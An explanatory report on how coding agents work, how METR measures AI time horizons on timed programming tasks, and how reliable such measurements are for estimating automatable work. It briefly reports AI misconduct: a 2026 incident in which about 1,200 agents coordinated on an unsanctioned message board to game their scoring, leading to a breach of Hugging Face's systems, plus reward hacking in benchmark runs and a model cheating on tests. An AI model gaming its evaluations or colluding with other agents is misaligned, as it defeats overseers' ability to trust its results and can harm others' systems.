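# How fast coding agents have improved, how many AI agents are in use, and what this implies for automating work tasks

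## Coding agents, deployed agents and work tasks: the basic concepts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. A coding agent is an AI agent with tools for reading, writing, running and testing code. Given a programming task, it can search a body of code, change it, run the result and repeat these steps by itself until the change works or something stops it.

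Code is text that a computer can run to check whether it works, so researchers can test AI on whole programming tasks more easily than on most other work. Economists and companies want to know how far the results apply to other work, how much paid work AI agents could do, and how much they already do. The *automatable share* of work is the part of tasks or hours that AI could do under stated conditions, while the *automated share* is the part it actually does in place of people. The two are easy to confuse. Deployed agents are those working for a user or a company rather than being tested. Their number is relevant to the automated share, but it is unclear what should count as one agent.

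### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose customers of an online shop cannot log in when their password ends in a space. A developer asks a coding agent to find the cause, fix it and submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code base.

The model receives that request as part of a longer text, the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what else OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes in the prompt: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, rules about files and network access, and the name of the current folder. The model can respond with a message for the user or request a tool call, such as a command that searches the files for the word "password". The software around the model, not the model itself, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model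 for another response. The cycle ends when a response contains no tool call.

For the login bug, the search might return a list of files, and the next tool calls open the login code and its existing tests. The agent writes a new test that logs in with a password ending in a space. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the complaint. The login code passes both the e-mail address and the password through a function that trims stray spaces, so the agent edits the file to skip that function and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because a customer who types a space after her e-mail address can no longer log in. The error message goes into the prompt like any other output, and the agent edits the file again to restore trimming for e-mail addresses only. Every test now passes. The agent writes a description of the change, submits the pull request for review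 and ends with a short message to the developer.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation that follows the same pattern in four passes. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, then opens two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports back. A larger request can take dozens or hundreds of tool calls.

The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, is the *scaffold*; many engineers say "harness". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A good deal of the agent's behaviour comes from the scaffold. For example, the standing instructions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, require it to verify a bug with a test before trying to fix it, and forbid it to start a pull request unless the user has explicitly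 asked for one (*CodeScout*, 2026). The scaffold also manages the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Each tool call lengthens the prompt, and when the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary. Detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost when this happens, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

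The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's length, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues point out. Researchers often measure how long the task takes a person instead. The *time horizon*, a common measure of agents' progress, is based on this human completion time.

### Chatbots, code completion and agents

Without tools, a model can only reply in text. A plain chatbot might well propose the right edit for the login bug, but the developer would have to find the file, paste it into the chat, copy the edit back, run the tests and paste in the error about e-mail addresses. The developer would be doing by hand the steps that an agent carries out in its loop. Code completion does even less. It suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion.

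Code completion came first. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, released a preview of its completion tool Copilot in June 2021. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made it normal to ask for code in conversation. Over the next two years, AI companies trained models to call tools, and research agents such as SWE-agent (2024) began to work through bug reports from public projects. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) reports that since that year, publicly available systems have been able to run code, browse the web, operate a desktop and work for hours on a goal with many steps. By 2026 a coding agent could also hand parts of its task to subagents, each with its own context window, and get a summary back from each. Some groups of agents have been far larger. *Harder Than the Task*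 (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their own scoring, which led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

### Why economists divide jobs into tasks

A new machine rarely does everything that a worker did. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of airports, where check-in machines took over handing out boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped gate agents rebook passengers and issue new tickets. It is easier to judge whether computers replace gate agents by looking at each task separately, so economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Autor defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and skills as a worker's capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction also matters for AI,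 because a model that answers exam questions about programming has shown something like a skill but has not yet completed a work task.

The standard list of work tasks in the United States is the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a free database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0, which came out in August 2026 according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), contains 18,838 task statements. The taxonomy has 1,016 occupation titles, 923 of which have detailed data. Workers in the occupations and outside experts rate how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are.

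The O\*NET profile of software developers lists 17 tasks. The login bug falls under one of them, which covers correcting errors in existing software, adapting it to new hardware and improving its performance. Other tasks include consulting customers, preparing reports, coordinating installations, supervising programmers and training users. An agent that fixed every bug would therefore cover only part of one task, but that part could still take up more than a seventeenth of a developer's working time. Bug fixing may fill one developer's week and take up little of another's, and O\*NET rates tasks by importance and frequency, not hours. Estimating the share of working time therefore requires choosing a weight for each task, and the result depends on those weights.

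Autor also cautions that a single list for an occupation hides the differences between the people in it and gives a static picture of work that keeps changing. (The list for developers includes supervising programmers and technicians, but not supervising AI agents.) He finds many of the rating scales vague and says he is "at best only moderately comfortable" with such databases. Researchers use O\*NET anyway because nothing else is as detailed.

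### Automating a task and assisting with it

Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, and either people or machines can do each of these tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this example to introduce a formal model of automation. They arrange all the tasks in production on a scale from N − 1 to N. Machines and software can do every task up to I, and only people can do those beyond it. In the simplest version of the model, people's share of the tasks is N − I. Automation raises I, which reduces that share. Inventing new tasks for people raises N, which increases it. A technology that makes people more productive at the tasks they already do changes neither I nor N.

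Much AI use falls between helping with a task and taking it over. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño define levels of AI involvement with agents in mind. In augmentation, a person does the task and the AI helps step by step. In partial delegation, an agent completes substantial parts of the task from a stated goal, but a person still performs at least one essential step or reviews and corrects the work before it is used. In full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

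These levels differ from *exposure*, a rating of whether AI could do or speed up a task, which raters make without watching AI do it. A highly exposed task can still require a person. For example, a model can greatly shorten the writing of a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign the report. An agent can also do all of a task that has low exposure to chatbots. A chatbot saves little time on reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do the entire reconciliation.

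When an agent fixes the login bug and a developer properly reviews the change, the task is partially delegated. The agent does the searching and editing, and the developer takes on a review that a colleague used to do or that nobody did before. By convention, this might count as one automated task, half of one, or assistance, and estimates of how much work AI does can differ for that reason alone.

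### Five conditions between an ability and automated work

Lee (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes capability, the tasks AI systems can perform at a given quality and cost, from realized use, the tasks they perform in practice. Many factors affect whether capability leads to use, including costs, data, governance rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and the quality required for the next step in the process. These factors can be grouped into five conditions, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

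| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the task at all | Benchmarks and timed tests; exposure ratings where nobody has run a test | Whether it would succeed again, and outside the test |
| It does the task reliably | Repeated runs of the same task, also with altered wording or faulty tools | Whether the people who need the work would take it |
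| People accept the result | Reviewers' verdicts, merged pull requests, trials on real projects | How much human time went into getting there |
| Delegating costs less than doing | Field experiments, company data on time and spending | Whether other workers and firms would save as much |
| An organisation hands the task over | Usage records, counts of deployed agents, surveys | Whether the work was any good |

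A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually yields an average success rate. The average reveals little about reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time may always succeed on one half of the tasks and always fail on the other, or it may have an even chance of success on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by running each task several times, finding its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A manager could work with the first after learning which tasks to give it. The paper treats this kind of consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The others are robustness (whether the agent still performs well when a request is reworded or a tool fails), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its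 results) and safety (limits on the damage when it fails).

Even a dependable agent may produce work that a project's maintainers don't want. Automated tests check only what somebody thought to test, and maintainers care about more than that. The online shop's maintainers, for example, might reject a working fix that duplicates a function they already have. The benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) points the agent to a project's published contributor guidelines and asks for a written pull-request description as well as the fix.

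Next comes money and time. The human time that goes into specifying a delegated task and verifying the result is its *checking cost*. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the cost to a worker who delegates has two parts, the cost of verifying and the expected cost of redoing the task after finding an error:

cost of delegating = V + (1 − p) × d × W

Here V is the time spent writing the request and checking the result, p the chance that the AI gets the task right, d the chance that the check catches an error and W the time the task takes by hand. The formula leaves out the price of running the agent. Suppose the login bug would take the developer 60 minutes to fix, the agent is right four times in five and the check catches every error. If writing and checking take 15 minutes, delegation takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes on average. If they take 50 minutes, the average is 62, and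 the developer might as well do the work. The break-even point is 48 minutes. The formula also leaves out the firm's losses from errors that the check misses. A sloppy check that finds only half the errors in the same 15 minutes lowers the developer's average to 21 minutes, but leaves the shop with the broken logins.

The comparison also depends on what people cost. Autor notes that Nissan used many robots to build cars in Japan but far fewer in India, where labour was cheaper, although the technology was available in both countries. With AI agents, the comparison also depends on the cost of someone competent to check their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the concern that firms will have a financial incentive to deploy agents on high-stakes expert tasks without affordable human oversight.

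Finally, someone in charge has to hand the task over, and the agent has to be able to work within the organisation the task belongs to. Barres and colleagues describe an employee who must determine the official service dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential. They call this organisational difficulty. A task has only technical difficulty when its goal, inputs and authority to act are all given. Most benchmarks supply all three, so an agent could pass a test on service dates and still be unable to determine them at the firm. Law and liability can also block a handover, as with the radiologist's signature.

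Organisations sometimes hand a task to an agent before the other conditions hold, so usage alone does not prove that the agent does the work well. Lee notes that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest constraints. The tasks agents already do are therefore probably among the easier ones to delegate and unrepresentative of the rest.

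## Timed programming tasks and the pace of improvement

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Models fail nearly every task when a benchmark comes out, and once they pass nearly every task, nobody can use it to tell which model is better. Tracking progress over many years used to mean comparing an easy test from one year with a much harder test from another and guessing how far apart they were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time as a single scale. The researchers, from METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, timed people on programming tasks of very different lengths and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent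 succeeds four times in five, is shorter.

### How METR times people and tests agents

The original 170 tasks came from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours.

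Kwa and colleagues give examples of how the work changes with task length. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. Software scores every attempt. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a threshold for success.

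METR then paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks against the clock. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review on the programmer's blog emptysqua.re. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People also found the tasks hard, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench.

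METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish a task in 30 minutes, 60 minutes and 4 hours, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. David Rein of METR said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose this method so that people who take far longer than others don't dominate the estimate. Rein also thought that failures are informative, since a task that experts fail is probably harder, but that using this information well would take more attempts per task. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate or on the time the task took during quality checks.

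To test an agent, METR first chooses a scaffold and tries it on a separate set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six independent times on each test task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Eight runs were typical in early 2026, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and rescore them if necessary.

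The last step is to turn thousands of passes and failures into a single number. Agents almost always succeed at tasks of a few seconds and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This form makes it clearer that success depends on the logarithm of human time. Doubling a task's length cuts the agent's odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

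METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close relatives, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

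At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results.

### Recovering two curves from published horizons

METR publishes two horizons for most models, and these are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes (70 minutes). The slope follows from the second formula:

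70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(719/70) = 1.386 / 2.329 ≈ 0.60

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.60, or about two thirds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from March 2026, has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, which gives a much steeper slope of 1.02. Putting other task lengths into the first formula gives these predictions:

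| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | over 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 12% |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini is predicted to succeed more often on tasks shorter than about two hours. A company that needs a dependable agent for short jobs might reasonably prefer Gemini, even though it ranks lower on the 50% horizon, METR's best-known measure. The gaps in the upper rows are small, though, and METR suspects that a few failures on very easy tasks make the predicted success curve for Opus 4.6 flatter than it should be. The last row is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks behind these figures takes a person more than 30 hours.

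The same arithmetic gives Opus 4.6 a 90% horizon of 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The 99% figure is not a reliable estimate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the drop from twelve hours to 18 minutes shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate a user needs.

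### From two seconds to a working week

The table lists some of the models that METR has measured since 2019, with 95% intervals in brackets for three of them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes (2 to 7 minutes) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes) |
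| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | probably at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The rows come from three sets of tasks. METR measured the first three models on its original suite, the next four on a larger one from January 2026, and GPT-6 Astra on a longer one from November. On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The figure for Opus 4.6 is corrected, but those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from January, before the correction.

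To calculate a doubling time, METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line. It uses only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, so a weaker model released later does not affect the fit. As a rough check, the table shows the horizon growing from two seconds for GPT-2 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 72 months. That is a factor of 1,800, or 10.8 doublings, which means one doubling every 6.7 months. Kwa and colleagues estimated approximately seven months from all their data for 2019 to 2025, and they suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

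Later data supported that suspicion. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The next table gives the doubling times for both suites and for the November update, with intervals where METR published them. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

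| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original suite | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

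Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But the change of tasks can't explain all of the acceleration, because the original suite also shows faster doubling since 2024 than over the full period. A speed-up since 2024 therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain. Plans that assume seventeenfold growth a year rather than sevenfold rely on a short period and a particular set of tasks.

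By early 2026 the suite was running out of hard tasks. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March Opus 4.6 had already reached about twelve hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally, and the top of its interval is more than twelve times the bottom. The estimate was imprecise because the suite had few tasks left that the agent often failed, and METR needs many such tasks to find where an agent's success rate falls to one half. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others were estimates.

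Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task suite can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, was still within the reliable range and more than two and a half times that of Opus 4.6.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now included tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information,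 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It gives no interval for either figure. A working week of about 40 hours would be at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

The "week" is less certain than the hours and minutes of earlier years because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In its March analysis of the older suite, METR calculated that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that METR puts at 40 hours could easily take ten hours or 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not. If METR overestimated every task by the same factor, each horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is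 one reason to trust the pace of improvement more than the horizon lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzes METR's data, also suggests this. The shape of the curve is also in dispute, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) proposes a more flexible one.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven to eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. This calculation assumes that the pace holds and that the 40-hour estimate is about right, but it shows how far the newer figures have shifted the 2025 forecast.

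### What a time horizon does not mean

An agent with a twelve-hour horizon can finish a twelve-hour task in less than twelve hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a piece of code in one go. An agent can run for days without having a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

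A manager also cannot tell from a horizon alone whether an agent will succeed at a particular task of that length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent scores at least two thirds on the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues.

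The human times come from METR's testers, who are skilled but have never seen the code before, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. On a small number of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

The login bug at the online shop would take the shop's own developer 60 minutes to fix. On the curve for Opus 4.6, a 60-minute task has an 81% chance of success. But if a contractor would need five times as long, the bug should be treated as a five-hour task, and the chance falls to 63%. If the contractor would need eighteen times as long, it falls to 44%. If writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and the check catches every error, delegating would take an average of about 37 minutes of the developer's time at the 63% chance and 49 minutes at the 44% chance.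 Delegating would still save time in both cases, but much less than the horizon seems to suggest.

Finally, these horizons only cover tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and a goal that software can check, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that software can't check.

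### Two other measures from Epoch AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Much like METR's curve, it uses the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty to predict how well the model will do. In METR's formula, log h is the ability and log t, the logarithm of human time, is the difficulty. Epoch instead estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so it can include benchmarks on which no person has been timed. It can also compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

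Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). At the earlier rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places these two models at the top of the index, though neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

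A gain of fourteen points a year is compatible with a tenfold increase in time horizon, although it may sound much slower. A steady gain in points forms a straight line, as does a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals when plotted on a logarithmic scale. If both trends hold, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly four points on the index. The index therefore supports METR's finding of rapid, sustained progress, using many tests that METR did not choose. The support is only partial, because AI companies train their models for the skills that benchmarks measure, and a shared bias towards those skills would raise both lines. The index also cannot confirm how long the time horizons are, because points cannot be converted into hours of work.

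Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark comes closer to measuring the level of agents' ability, because it tests single pieces of work that are much larger than a typical benchmark task. Agents have to rebuild whole programs, which gets around the shortage of long tasks that limited METR's suite. Many existing programs took people weeks or months to write, and a rebuilt program is easy to check, because software can run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The task is also hard to split into independent pieces, since the parts of a program have to work together.

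However, rebuilding programs is a poor guide to the pace of progress. The obvious measure is the size of the largest program an agent can rebuild, but a program with twice as many lines may take a person much more or much less than twice as long. The work is also unusually well defined, because an agent that is unsure what the new program should do can check the behaviour of the old one. A developer starting from a customer's vague request has no such reference. Success on MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep a large body of code consistent over a long task, but much weaker evidence that it could work out what to build.

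## How far programming test scores can be trusted

METR arrived at twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by choosing a set of tasks, timing people on them, scoring the agent's attempts and fitting a curve to the results. Critics have objected to each step, and METR's own researchers have raised several of the objections. SWE-bench, another widely quoted benchmark, scores coding agents on repairs to real software, and it has had trouble with faulty tests and leaked answers.

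### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, their model is

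log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that an AI model completes a task, α is the model's ability, t is the task's human time and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve to fit the data, as long as it never decreases.

Their fitted line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their line to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Its predictions were better than the straight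 line's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same curve, so recent horizons hardly change.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's ability α in place of its horizon, the rescaled points followed METR's published figures almost exactly. They are more worried about tasks longer than METR's longest, which take people about 30 hours, because difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, say between one week and one month, horizons could rise from a week to a month without much gain in ability.

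In the same analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent's success therefore depends mostly on the task and much less on luck, so trying again after a failure will help less often than the success rate suggests.

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. Gregory Lewis states it in the title of an August 2026 essay that Nguyen and Fithian cite, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but they don't settle by how much. Progress since 2019 rises ever more steeply when charted in hours, follows a straight line when charted in doublings, and levels off when charted as the share of METR's tasks that models pass, and all three charts are correct. Human time is a practical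 unit because employers already pay for work by the hour, whereas a point of "ability" has no meaning outside the test. But that is no reason to think that the step from one hour to two matters as much to an employer as the step from 20 hours to 40.

### How far a single estimate can move

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 using several methods it considered about as reasonable as the published one. The table gives some of the results. The figures for the shared slope and the eight-hour cap were calculated from percentages in the note.

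| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (published figure) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Cap every task length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Give all models the same slope | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
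| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, a better record on short tasks paradoxically lowers the horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50% later. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. Giving all models the same slope avoids much of this problem, and it predicted results on unseen task families better than any other method METR tried. An estimate of eight hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, rather than twelve, would therefore be defensible.

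About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model may have seen the answers. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizon by at most 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, almost entirely because of four machine learning problems on which it succeeded 86 to 100% of the time, while its predecessor succeeded at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of optimization problem. Even so, a few tasks accounted for almost five hours of the model's estimated horizon.

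To correct for errors in the human times, METR added more random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out anything from no correction to a 60% reduction in the horizon.

All the figures in the table fall in the lower part of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Halving a horizon removes one doubling, or about four months of progress at METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling. That is a modest delay on a trend that began in 2019, but it matters more for the recent acceleration. METR found that errors in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. If the errors inflate only the newest models' horizons, they also make the latest part of the trend too steep.

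METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged suite of January 2026, the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. This is only a partial test, because the two suites share most of their tasks, and a suite built from scratch could produce different figures.

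### Whether the human times are too long or too short

There are good reasons to think that METR's time horizons are too long. METR believes it probably overestimates how long an expert would need for a task, because its testers are new to the code. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of the tasks. When many estimates are uncertain, the highest are more likely to be too high than too low, so METR suspects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks.

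Long tasks are also scarce, with only five of the 228 taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In a post quoted by Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is "extremely noisy."

The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* asks why METR hasn't done so, given its money, and includes a reply from someone at METR that money isn't the only obstacle. METR helped Epoch AI make MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, but MirrorCode's tasks turned out to be less representative than the existing ones, and models had solved part of the benchmark before it was finished.

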